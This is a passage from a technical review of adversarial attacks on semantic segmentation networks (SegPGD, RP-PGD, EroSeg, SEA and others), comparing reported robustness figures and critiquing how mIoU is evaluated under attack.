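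Their results also suggest why the choice of attack might matter so little on DeepLabv3. On a normally trained version, three steps of PGD leave an mIoU of 11.0%, SegPGD 6.8% and CosPGD 4.7%. On the version trained with PGD, the same attacks leave 21.1%, 20.6% and 20.6%. Adversarial training removes most of the weighted attacks' advantage over PGD, so the three attacks probably supply about equally damaging examples in the later part of training.

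The UNet does not fit this explanation. The three attacks are also within 0.2 points of each other after three steps on the PGD-trained UNet, yet training with CosPGD produced a very different network. Something other than the strength of the finished attack must be responsible, perhaps an effect early in training or a single lucky run. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, which would help to decide between these possibilities.

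### RP-PGD: regions and prototypes

SegPGD sorts pixels afresh at every step. RP-PGD, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, also takes their history into account and divides them into three regions:

- The True Region holds pixels that the network has labelled correctly at every step so far.
- The Boundary Region holds pixels that were correct on the clean image and became wrong at some step. They stay in this region even if they recover.
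- The False Region holds pixels that were already wrong on the clean image.

At step $i$ of $N$, the cross-entropy of each region gets the weight

$$\lambda_{T} = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{B} = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{F} = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

The Boundary weight equals SegPGD's weight for wrong pixels, and the True weight is only $1/(2N)$ below SegPGD's weight for correct ones. One substantive difference from SegPGD is that the False Region keeps a small, constant weight. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a test in which fewer than 1% of initially wrong pixels became correct during 100 steps of PGD.

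The other change affects fooled pixels that become correct again. Zhang and colleagues introduced the Boundary Region to prevent this, but a pixel that does recover keeps the Boundary weight, which is always below the True weight. SegPGD would return the pixel to the correct group and increase its weight.

The second part of RP-PGD attacks the network's features, the numbers from which its last layer reads off the classes. For each class, the program averages the features of the True Region pixels that the network assigns to it. This average is the class's prototype. The attack then raises the cosine similarity between the prototypes of different classes, so that dog and sofa, say, become harder to tell apart. The full objective is

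$$L_{RP} = 0.75\,L_{\text{region}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{prototype}}.$$

RP-PGD is a stronger attack than SegPGD mostly because of its prototype term. On a PGD3-AT PSPNet for PASCAL VOC, 100 steps with the region term alone left an mIoU of 9.8%, about the same as the 9.7% that Gu and colleagues measured with SegPGD on that type of network. Adding the prototype term lowered it to 7.7%. If RP-PGD also proves better for training, the reason may be the attack on features rather than the pixel weights. The ablation doesn't settle this, because it tested the two terms as attacks on networks that were already trained.

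For training, Zhang and colleagues followed the DDC-AT setup and reported these values of mIoU (%) under PGD100:

| Network and dataset | SegPGD3-AT | CosPGD3-AT | RP-PGD3-AT | SegPGD7-AT | CosPGD7-AT | RP-PGD7-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 13.0 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 26.0 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 15.2 | 13.9 | 22.7 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 14.5 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 23.1 |
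| DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC | 18.2 | 18.0 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 28.1 |

RP-PGD-AT scores 2.9 to 7.5 points higher than SegPGD-AT in every comparison. Training against a stronger attack evidently does not guarantee a more robust network, since Agnihotri and colleagues found CosPGD to be a stronger attack than SegPGD, yet CosPGD-AT scores lower than SegPGD-AT in seven of the eight comparisons. On the Cityscapes PSPNet with seven steps, CosPGD-AT also scores two points below plain PGD7-AT.

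However, the table most likely compares networks that two groups trained with separate programs, which weakens the comparison. Zhang and colleagues state that they ran each experiment seven times and averaged the results, but their scores for ordinary training, PGD-AT and SegPGD-AT match those of Gu and colleagues to the last decimal under every attack. Independent training runs would not produce identical scores, so these rows most likely come from the earlier paper.

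Their scores for DDC-AT indicate how much that can matter. Under PGD100, they report 5.3% for the Cityscapes PSPNet, where Gu and colleagues found 13.0%, and 18.1% for the PASCAL VOC DeepLabv3, where Gu and colleagues found 8.6%. The DeepLabv3 difference of 9.5 points is greater than the largest lead of RP-PGD-AT.

Zhang and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on a PGD3-AT PSPNet. Those computed with RP-PGD lowered the RP-PGD3-AT DeepLabv3 to 15.1% on PASCAL VOC and 16.7% on Cityscapes. These figures replace the table's 22.8% and 22.7% as upper bounds. The ranking was unchanged, with PGD3-AT at 8.7% and SegPGD3-AT at 9.2% on PASCAL VOC. This somewhat supports RP-PGD-AT, though it had the advantage of training on the attack that produced the perturbations.

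### EroSeg-AT: uncertain pixels first

The newest of these methods, from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, selects pixels by confidence, meaning the largest class probability at the pixel. EroSeg starts from correctly labelled pixels with a confidence below $\tau_0 = 0.8$ and then raises the threshold:

$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \beta = 0.8.$$

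The threshold rises from 0.91 at the first step to 0.96 at the second, 0.98 at the third and above 0.999 by the seventh. The attack raises the cross-entropy of the selected pixels, weighting foreground pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3.

CosPGD and TsallisPGD initially favour pixels that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The argument is that these pixels take the longest to flip. EroSeg instead starts with uncertain pixels, on the grounds that they flip easily and then undermine the context their neighbours depend on.

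The contrast is weaker in practice, because cross-entropy already gives a pixel correctly classified with a confidence of 0.98 about a tenth of the weight of one at 0.8. By the third step, the pixels EroSeg excludes would have contributed very little anyway, unless there are so many that their contributions add up. The result is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on the foreground.

An experiment used to motivate the confidence rule has the same problem. Attacking only correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had almost no effect, which the EroSeg paper takes as a sign that such pixels are stable. But the cross-entropy gradient is zero at a probability of 1, so these pixels gave the attack no gradient to follow. A loss computed directly from the logits, as in DAG, would be a fairer test.

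The reason for the foreground weights is clearer. Twenty of the 21 classes in PASCAL VOC are foreground, so errors on foreground pixels lower mIoU most. The rule transfers less well to Cityscapes, which has no background class among its 19 scored classes. The formula treats label 0 as background, but label 0 is road in the usual Cityscapes numbering.

EroSeg-AT has the highest mIoU in nearly every column of the results. With seven training steps, it gave the Cityscapes PSPNet an mIoU of 21.4% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 20.7% for PGD7-AT and 20.9% for RP-PGD7-AT. Across both networks and datasets, it leads the next best method under PGD20 by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The paper reports a larger margin with seven steps, an average of 34.0% against 31.5% for "existing methods", but the 31.5% is an average over four other methods. The average lead over RP-PGD-AT alone is a little over one point.

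### Opposite results for the same method

The EroSeg experiments repeat the comparison between SegPGD-AT and PGD-AT on the same two designs and datasets, with the opposite result. The table shows SegPGD-AT's mIoU minus PGD-AT's, in points, under 20 steps of PGD.

| Network, dataset and training steps | Gu and colleagues | EroSeg paper |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 3 | +7.9 | +1.8 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 7 | +0.8 | −4.7 |
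| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes, 3 | +5.3 | −2.6 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes, 7 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC, 3 | +3.4 | −0.4 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC, 7 | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC, 3 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC, 7 | +5.5 | −0.6 |

Both papers also tested 10 steps of PGD and the CW attack, an older method from image classification. Across all three attacks, SegPGD-AT is ahead in 23 of 24 comparisons in one paper and behind in 19 of 24 in the other.

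Some of this must come from the training itself, which differed a great deal between the two papers. PGD7-AT lowers the PSPNet's clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 76.6% to 75.0% in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, but from 72.8% to 56.2% in the EroSeg experiments. On Cityscapes, the ordinarily trained PSPNet scores 74.0% in one paper and 59.2% in the other. Image size, tiling and training length could all contribute, but neither paper isolates their effects.

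The step size is another candidate. The EroSeg paper lists α = 0.001 among its settings without defining α, which normally stands for the step size. If it does here, each step is a tenth as large as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Three steps would then move a colour value by less than one of the eight levels allowed, and 20 steps would move it by only five. Training and testing with such a weak attack would provide little evidence about robustness at 8/255.

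EroSeg-AT also has the best clean score of the five adversarial training methods on every network and dataset. A stronger training attack usually lowers clean accuracy, as in the same experiments on PASCAL VOC, where PGD7-AT has lower clean scores than PGD3-AT. EroSeg-AT may avoid this trade-off, or its attack may be easier to learn to resist. PGD20, the strongest attack in the comparison, has too few steps to distinguish these explanations.

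### Why a good attack loss can be a poor training loss

Croce and colleagues designed three pixel-weighted losses for their attacks and also tried them in adversarial training. They found no improvement over cross-entropy and went back to it. They say this was to be expected, because the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon divergence good for attacking a segmentation network also make it bad for training one.

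A network has the most to learn from the misclassified pixels that an attacker can neglect. When the right class has a probability of 0.01, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is about 43 times smaller than the cross-entropy gradient, so minimising the Jensen-Shannon loss in training would barely correct the worst mistakes. Masked cross-entropy would be worse, because it gives misclassified pixels no gradient.

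This reasoning applies to a loss that the trainer minimises. It does not apply to SegPGD-AT, which weights pixels only while computing the perturbation and then trains with plain cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues do not specify whether they used their losses to compute the perturbation or to train the network, and they publish no scores for these attempts. Their negative result is a reason to doubt pixel weighting, but it does not refute SegPGD-AT.

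The training setups also differ. Croce and colleagues trained on fully adversarial batches at a radius of 4/255, mostly with five attack steps. Gu and colleagues, Agnihotri and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues left half of each batch clean. If training on this mixture leads a network to obstruct PGD, as Halmosi and Jelasity suspect, a weighted training attack might make the obstruction more effective without making the network harder to fool. The gains of SegPGD-AT and RP-PGD-AT were measured mainly with PGD.

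In one group's experiments, SegPGD-AT withstood 100 steps of PGD better than PGD-AT when both used the same amount of computation for training. This does not establish that the weighting makes networks more robust in general, since another group found the reverse and the effect is smaller than the differences between laboratories. To settle the question, someone would have to train one network design several times with each attack, using the same number of steps and the same share of clean images, and then test every copy with strong attacks not used to train any of them. None of the four papers proposing these training attacks reports such an experiment.

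## Which reported robustness survived stronger attacks?

In 2024, two groups published new tests of the earlier networks, using several strong attacks on every image. Croce and colleagues combined three attacks, and Halmosi and colleagues combined ten. In both groups' tests, every network trained on half-adversarial batches lost practically all its accuracy at 8/255. Networks trained only on adversarial examples generally kept part of their accuracy. The robustly initialised networks of Croce and colleagues kept most of their accuracy on PASCAL VOC at 4/255, the radius they were trained for.

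### SEA: three attacks on each image

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three separate attacks on each image, using masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon loss. Each attack runs for 300 steps of APGD with the shrinking radius, so each image takes 900 gradient computations. For each image, SEA keeps the result that leaves the fewest pixels correctly classified.

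An ensemble of attacks keeps the result with the fewest correct pixels for each image, so its accuracy is never higher than that of its strongest attack alone. If one attack leaves 60% of pixels correct on a first image and 20% on a second, and another leaves 30% and 50%, each averages 40%, but the ensemble keeps 30% and 20% and averages 25%. The ensemble gains most when different images are vulnerable to different attacks. On a robustly initialised PSPNet for PASCAL VOC at 8/255, the best single loss left 53.4% of pixels correct and SEA left 50.6%. Selecting results image by image is not exact for mIoU, which pools the pixels of all images, so SEA searches for a damaging combination instead.

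Longer PGD attacks had already removed most of the robustness reported for the DDC-AT PSPNet on PASCAL VOC. At a perturbation size of 8/255, Croce and colleagues measured an mIoU of 1.3% under 300 steps of SegPGD and 0.0% under SEA.

They also tested the network at 2/255, where SegPGD left 3.9% of pixels correct and SEA left 0.2%. A network that mislabels 96% of pixels is hardly robust by either figure, though they think the SegPGD result still indicates robustness. SEA makes more difference on networks that do resist attack. On the robustly initialised UPerNet for PASCAL VOC at 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correct and SEA left 28.1%. Over half of that gap probably comes from the optimiser, because SegPGD left only 35.9% when Matyasko and colleagues ran it with APGD and the shrinking radius.

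### A battery of ten attacks

Halmosi and colleagues wanted attacks that differ in more than their loss, so they used two based on projected Adam, four from SEA and four that search for the smallest sufficient perturbation.

One of the projected Adam attacks raises ordinary cross-entropy. The other, PAdam-Cos, lowers the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct label map. As the formula is printed, it treats all the logits of an image as one long vector $u$:

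$$\cos(u,y) = \frac{\sum_{i} u_{i,y_i}}{\sqrt{N}\,\|u\|_2}.$$

The numerator sums the logits of the correct classes, weighting every pixel equally regardless of the network's confidence. The denominator prevents the attack from making progress just by shrinking all logits together. CosPGD also uses a cosine, but as a weight on each pixel's cross-entropy.

Halmosi and colleagues' robust mIoU scores may be somewhat too high, because none of their attacks was designed to lower mIoU. Their four SEA attacks come from an earlier, 2023 version of the ensemble. Both that version and the published one include masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss. The 2023 version also included SegPGD's loss, under the name balanced cross-entropy, and a masked spherical loss, which scales a pixel's logits to length one and then lowers the correct class's logit. The published SEA replaced those two with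 the class-balanced loss, which is designed to lower mIoU.

The remaining four attacks are ALMAProx (the ALMA prox attack described earlier), PDPGD, and DAG with two different step sizes. ALMAProx and PDPGD belong to the same family of methods, which alternate between making pixels wrong and shrinking the perturbation. They solve a different problem from PGD:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{such that enough pixels are wrong.}$$

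For ALMAProx, "enough" means 99%. The answer may exceed the permitted radius, so Halmosi and colleagues scale it down:

$$\delta_{\text{clipped}} = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta^*\|_\infty}\Big)\,\delta^*.$$

The paper's version of this formula has "max", but only the smaller of the two perturbations stays within the radius. If the largest change in δ* is 20 levels and the radius is 8, the whole perturbation shrinks to 40% of its size, so a colour value that had changed by 10 levels now changes by 4. PGD's projection would have cut the 10 to 8, using more of the radius.

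The minimum-perturbation attacks can therefore expose fragile networks but are poor at measuring robust ones. On the ordinary and half-adversarial Cityscapes networks, ALMAProx left between 0.8% and 1.2% of pixels correct, about the 1% at which it is designed to stop. On the four fully adversarial networks, it left 81% to 82% correct, compared with 83% to 85% on clean images. It presumably needed a perturbation much larger than the radius to fool these networks, and scaling the perturbation down removed most of its effect. These attacks also ignore background pixels, which limits the damage they can do on PASCAL VOC.

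### The collapse of half-adversarial training

Halmosi and colleagues ran the battery of attacks on 22 adversarially trained networks at 8/255. Of these, 20 were PSPNets or DeepLabv3s, and 12 of the 20 had been trained on batches in which half the examples were adversarial. Their table gives these pixel accuracies (%), written as clean/robust.

| Training | Adversarial share | PSPNet, VOC | DeepLabv3, VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes | DeepLabv3, Cityscapes |
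|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 91.9 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | half | 91.4 / 0.0 | 91.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 |
| PGD3-AT | half | 91.2 / 0.5 | 89.8 / 0.0 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 92.6 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD-AT | half | 88.2 / 0.2 | 88.2 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 |
| PGD3-AT | all | 79.3 / 39.3 | 80.1 / 46.2 | 83.8 / 51.5 | 84.7 / 48.4 |
| SegPGD-AT | all | 79.1 / 46.2 | 79.4 / 48.0 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 84.0 / 68.8 |

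The best of the 12 half-adversarial networks still classified about one pixel in 200 correctly under attack, and none had a robust mIoU above 0.06%. Croce and colleagues found a similar result for the PASCAL VOC PSPNets released with DDC-AT, where both DDC-AT and its half-adversarial baseline scored 0.0% at 4/255.

Half-adversarial training changed the networks slightly. Matyasko and colleagues attacked ordinary and DDC-AT PSPNets at radii of one colour level or less. The table shows the lowest pixel accuracy across their six attacks.

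| Radius | Ordinary, VOC | DDC-AT, VOC | Ordinary, Cityscapes | DDC-AT, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 32.4% | 67.0% | 6.5% | 62.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 4.2% | 27.7% | 0.2% | 26.2% |
| 1/255 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

Halmosi and colleagues estimate that DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT networks withstand perturbations below about 0.5/255, and ordinary networks those below about 0.25/255. They consider the difference practically insignificant because an ordinary image file stores whole colour levels, so the smallest change it can hold is 1/255. At that size, the DDC-AT networks have almost no robustness left.

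The conclusion about SegPGD-AT is less certain than the one about DDC-AT. Gu and colleagues never released their trained networks, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the published code and the same configuration as for PGD-AT, which apparently means three attack steps. The seven-step networks had the best published scores, but nobody outside the original group has tested them.

The retrained networks also differ from the originals on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, the original seven-step PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 74.5%, close to DDC-AT's 76.0% under a similar procedure with tiles and mirrored copies. Under the plainer procedure of Halmosi and colleagues, DDC-AT scored 67.5% and the retrained PSPNet only 51.6%, so the retraining evidently did not reproduce the original PASCAL VOC network. The gap was much smaller on Cityscapes, where DDC-AT scored 63.9% and the retrained PSPNet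 59.7%.

The original networks would still probably fail. The result was the same across two designs, two datasets and three training methods, and the failed networks all trained on half-adversarial batches. But more attack steps might have helped, and nobody can check without the original networks. Neither re-evaluation covers CosPGD-AT, RP-PGD-AT or EroSeg-AT, which also train partly on clean images. Their reported gains have not yet been tested against an attack ensemble of this kind.

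### What the fully adversarial networks kept

Switching to fully adversarial batches raised robust accuracy from zero to between 39% and 70%. On PASCAL VOC, however, those figures overstate the networks' robustness, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set. A program that labelled everything as background would score 74% under any attack, and the PSPNets and DeepLabv3s trained on fully adversarial batches scored only about 80% on clean images. On foreground pixels alone, their robust accuracy was between 8.2% and 9.5%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that these networks mainly learned to predict and protect the background.

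When all training examples were adversarial, SegPGD-AT kept 18 to 20 points more accuracy under attack than PGD3-AT on Cityscapes. On PASCAL VOC, it kept 7 points more with PSPNet and 2 more with DeepLabv3. This comparison is close to the one missing from the papers that proposed pixel-weighted training, because both methods used the same share of clean images and most of the test attacks were not used in training. The results support the weighting, although the advantage in mIoU was much smaller, at 4 to 5 points on Cityscapes and half a point on PASCAL VOC. Each figure also comes from only one trained network.

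The robustly initialised networks did much better. Croce and colleagues measured these accuracies with SEA. "Tiny" and "small" are two sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone.

| Network and dataset | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 90.6% | 81.5% | 50.6% | 12.9% |
| UPerNet (tiny), PASCAL VOC | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| UPerNet (small), PASCAL VOC | 93.1% | 89.1% | 71.0% | 27.6% |
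| UPerNet (tiny), ADE20K | 70.5% | 55.5% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 69.1% | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

At an attack radius of 4/255, the two PASCAL VOC UPerNets lose only about four points of accuracy. Their mIoU falls further, from about 75% and 77% to 64.9% and 66.0%. On ADE20K, the networks keep about four fifths of their clean accuracy at 4/255 but less than half at 8/255, twice the radius used in training.

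Halmosi and colleagues independently tested both PASCAL VOC UPerNets at 8/255. Under the ten attacks, the tiny version classified 71.8% of pixels correctly and the small one 70.6%. Both figures are within half a point of SEA's, although the two groups prepared the images differently. On foreground pixels alone, the networks' accuracy was 53.0% and 55.5%, about six times that of the fully adversarial PSPNets and DeepLabv3s. The background therefore explains only part of the UPerNets' robust accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues still call these networks vulnerable because their mIoU is far lower when computed image by image.

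The agreement between the two tests is reassuring, but the tests are not fully independent because four of the ten attacks came from Croce and colleagues. The row labels in the supplement of Halmosi and colleagues are out of order, but matching the numbers to the main paper shows which attacks were most effective. On the tiny UPerNet, three of the SEA losses each left 73% to 74% of pixels correct. The two projected Adam attacks left about 81%, and the minimum-perturbation attacks left more than 90%, so the six attacks from outside SEA added little on this network.

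### No single attack was best everywhere

Other networks were weakest against other attacks. Halmosi and colleagues list each attack's result on the Cityscapes DeepLabv3s, as mIoU (%) computed for each image and then averaged:

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD3-AT, half | SegPGD-AT, half | PGD3-AT, all | SegPGD-AT, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 51.2 | 49.6 | 48.3 | 45.9 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
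| Projected Adam, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| Projected Adam, cosine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| SEA, masked spherical | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| SEA, SegPGD's loss | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 17.7 | 25.5 |
| ALMAProx | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
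| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| PDPGD | 1.5 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 32.3 | 31.9 |
| All ten combined | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 |

Projected Adam with the cosine loss was the strongest single attack on the ordinary network and all three half-adversarial ones, although its lead on the half-adversarial PGD3-AT network disappears after rounding. Jensen-Shannon was strongest on the fully adversarial PGD3-AT network, and projected Adam with plain cross-entropy was strongest on the fully adversarial SegPGD-AT network. The combination of attacks matched the best single attack on the ordinary network, where that attack had already reduced mIoU to zero, and beat it on the other five. On the two fully adversarial networks, the combination lowered mIoU by 1.3 points more than the best single attack.

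In the DAG rows, the attack with the smaller step reduced the ordinary network to 5.5% but left DDC-AT at 45.3%, close to its clean score. A tester who used only this attack would have greatly overestimated DDC-AT's robustness. DAG did no damage to the two fully adversarial networks.

In the last column, plain cross-entropy beat every reweighted loss, although it is normally the weakest of these losses. The same happened on the fully adversarial Cityscapes PSPNet trained with SegPGD. These networks may have adapted to attacks that reweight pixels as SegPGD does, which would leave them more exposed to the unweighted loss. This explanation is uncertain, because the networks trained the same way on PASCAL VOC do not show this pattern.

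The next table compares a single run of TsallisPGD, published two years later, with SEA on two robustly initialised networks. The last column combines several Tsallis attacks, each with a fixed $q$. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in per cent.

| Network and radius | TsallisPGD, one run | SEA, three runs | Several fixed values of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC, 4/255 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 88.6 / 64.4 |
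| UPerNet, VOC, 8/255 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 71.2 / 36.3 |
| UPerNet, VOC, 12/255 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 27.2 / 7.3 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K, 4/255 | 55.4 / 16.5 | 55.3 / 14.9 | 55.2 / 15.9 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K, 8/255 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 33.3 / 5.4 | 32.9 / 6.5 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K, 12/255 | 9.1 / 2.0 | 8.9 / 1.1 | 8.3 / 1.4 |

TsallisPGD uses a third of SEA's computation, and accuracy under it is within 2.6 points of accuracy under SEA in all six rows and within about a point in five of them. It is a good choice for comparing many networks when computation is limited. SEA's class-balanced loss lets it lower mIoU by up to 4.4 points more than TsallisPGD does.

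The combined Tsallis attacks reduce accuracy further than SEA in five of the six rows and match it in the other, so SEA's figures are not the true robust accuracy. But the reductions are less than a point, whereas SEA and the ten-attack battery had removed nearly all the robustness that earlier papers had reported for DDC-AT. For the robustly initialised networks, measured accuracy under gradient attacks seems to be stabilising.

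### SemSegBench and its 20-step test

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers many more networks with much shorter attacks. Its segmentation half, SemSegBench, tests 76 networks, nearly all trained without adversarial training. They range from older networks such as UNet to recent ones such as InternImage. The benchmark runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps each at 8/255, with a step size of 0.01, and uses the lowest mIoU as the network's reliability score. It also measures performance on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images.

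Twenty attack steps were enough to make almost all the networks fail completely at 8/255. On both ADE20K and Cityscapes, the scores were too close to zero to reveal any relationship with clean performance or anything else. This result extends the earlier findings from a few older designs to a wide range of newer ones and shows that progress on clean images has brought no robustness at this radius.

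Twenty steps are less reliable for ranking networks. Under PGD, Mask2Former appeared slightly more robust than the other networks. Its implementation provides no per-pixel loss, so the benchmark could not run SegPGD or CosPGD on it. A further test on ADE20K, with 40 steps of PGD at the smaller radius of 2/255, reduced Mask2Former's mIoU to 0.35% and that of a small version of SegFormer, another transformer design, to 3.8%. The appendix describes Mask2Former as "merely harder to attack", but the main text still cites Mask2Former's higher robustness as evidence that a larger network is not necessarily more reliable.

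An appendix on adversarially trained networks reprints scores from earlier papers, mostly after ten attack steps. It lists the DDC-AT PSPNet with a mIoU of 23.0% under CosPGD, about 30% of its clean score. From such figures, it concludes that training can improve reliability to some extent. That conclusion holds for the robustly initialised UPerNet in the same table, but not for DDC-AT, whose robustness had already fallen to zero in both re-evaluations a year earlier. The table also lists SEA with 100 steps, whereas Croce and colleagues used 300, and it appears to swap accuracy and mIoU in one row. The 2024 papers are a better source of scores for adversarially trained networks.

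### Gradient masking and the missing black-box attack

SEA, the ten-attack battery and SemSegBench all rely on the network's gradients. Gradient masking could therefore make all of them fail, in which case their agreement would not show that the network is robust. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, guards against this by adding a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Such an attack can try a change, keep it if the output gets worse, and repeat, so misleading gradients cannot stop it. Croce and colleagues describe developing an efficient black-box attack on segmentation as a separate research problem and leave it to future work.

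The steady fall in accuracy at larger radii is one sign that the networks of Croce and colleagues do not mask gradients, and a transfer test is another. They computed perturbations on other Segmenters and applied them to their robustly initialised Segmenter for ADE20K, which has a clean pixel accuracy of 69.1%. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 68.6% under perturbations from an ordinary Segmenter and 63.1% under those from an adversarially trained Segmenter with an ordinary backbone. SEA, which uses the target's own gradients, reduced it to 33.3%. When gradients are informative, an attack that uses them should do more damage than transferred perturbations. On the SegPGD3-AT DeepLabv3 of Gu and colleagues, by contrast, transferred perturbations did more damage than a direct PGD attack.

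The transfer test would detect severe masking but could easily miss a mild form. Perturbations often transfer poorly between networks, so a transferred attack can fail even when the direct attack has missed a weakness. Croce and colleagues also ran the test on only one target network.

Such checks matter more for the fully adversarial SegPGD-AT networks on Cityscapes. These networks still classify almost 70% of pixels correctly at 8/255, and the attack losses don't rank in their usual order on them. Halmosi and colleagues report that the networks which resisted their attacks keep some robustness only up to about 16/255, so gradient attacks do succeed at larger perturbations. A transfer test at 8/255, or a working black-box attack, would give better evidence that the 70% is real.

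## What does mIoU under attack hide?

A stronger attack tightens the bound on a network's robustness, but only for the score that the tester chose. That score can stay fairly high even when an attack erases the small objects from every image, or when the network labels nearly every pixel as background. It also depends on how the tester resizes and crops the images.

### mIoU depends on the whole test set

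The usual mIoU is class-wise. It adds up the pixel counts of all test images before it computes any ratio. With $M$ images and $K$ classes, and with $TP_{nk}$, $FP_{nk}$ and $FN_{nk}$ for the counts of class $k$ in image $n$, it is

$$\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{class}} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_n TP_{nk}}{\sum_n \left(TP_{nk}+FP_{nk}+FN_{nk}\right)}.$$

Because both sums run over the whole test set, the most damaging perturbation of one image depends on the results for the other images. Suppose an image contains a bird of 100 pixels. Attack A makes the network mislabel all of them. Attack B makes it mislabel only 50 of them, but also label 400 other pixels as bird. The table gives the IoU of the bird class in three situations.

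| Bird pixels in the other images | Attack A | Attack B | More damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0/100 = 0 | 50/500 = 0.10 | A |
| 900 correct, union of 1,000 | 900/1,100 = 0.82 | 950/1,500 = 0.63 | B |
| 100 correct, union of 1,000 | 100/1,100 = 0.09 | 150/1,500 = 0.10 | A |

An exact attack on mIoU would have to optimise the perturbations of all images together, which Croce and colleagues call intractable. They attack an upper bound instead. Dropping the false positives from the denominator can only raise the IoU of a class:

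$$\mathrm{IoU}_k=\frac{TP_k}{TP_k+FP_k+FN_k}\;\le\;\frac{TP_k}{TP_k+FN_k}=\frac{TP_k}{N_k}.$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of pixels that truly belong to class $k$. The labels fix this number, so no attack can change it. Averaging over the classes and splitting the counts by image gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{class}}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k}\frac{TP_k}{N_k}=\sum_{n}\sum_{k}\frac{TP_{nk}}{K\,N_k}.$$

The middle expression is class-balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. In the last expression, every correct pixel of class $k$ contributes $1/(K N_k)$ regardless of the other images, so an attacker can lower the bound one image at a time. The class-balanced masked loss does this, with $N_k$ counted on the training images to avoid using information from the test set.

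The bound does not depend on which wrong class a pixel receives. If the test set has 2,000 bicycle pixels, all labelled correctly, and an attack turns 1,000 wall pixels into bicycle, the IoU of bicycle falls from 1 to 2/3. Turning the same pixels into floor would hardly change the IoU of floor, which is a much larger class. The balanced loss gives the attacker no reason to prefer bicycle. According to *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the PASCAL VOC challenge ranked entries by class-balanced accuracy in 2007 and switched to IoU a year later because the older measure did not penalise false positives.

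The 40-step PGD test in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* shows roughly how loose the bound is. The SegFormer had a class-balanced accuracy of 6.7% and an mIoU of 3.8%, while Mask2Former had 0.97% and 0.35%. The bound was about two to three times the mIoU, which matters little when both numbers are close to zero.

### Choosing the worst result for each image

The same difficulty returns when a tester has run several attacks and wants the lowest mIoU that their results allow. Three attacks on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC allow $3^{1449}$ combinations, a number with 692 digits. Croce and colleagues search them greedily:

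1. Take the attack with the lowest mIoU on the whole test set, and use its result for every image.
2. Shuffle the images. For each one, check whether the result of another attack would lower the mIoU of the whole set, and switch if it would.
3. Repeat the second step until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes five to ten rounds.

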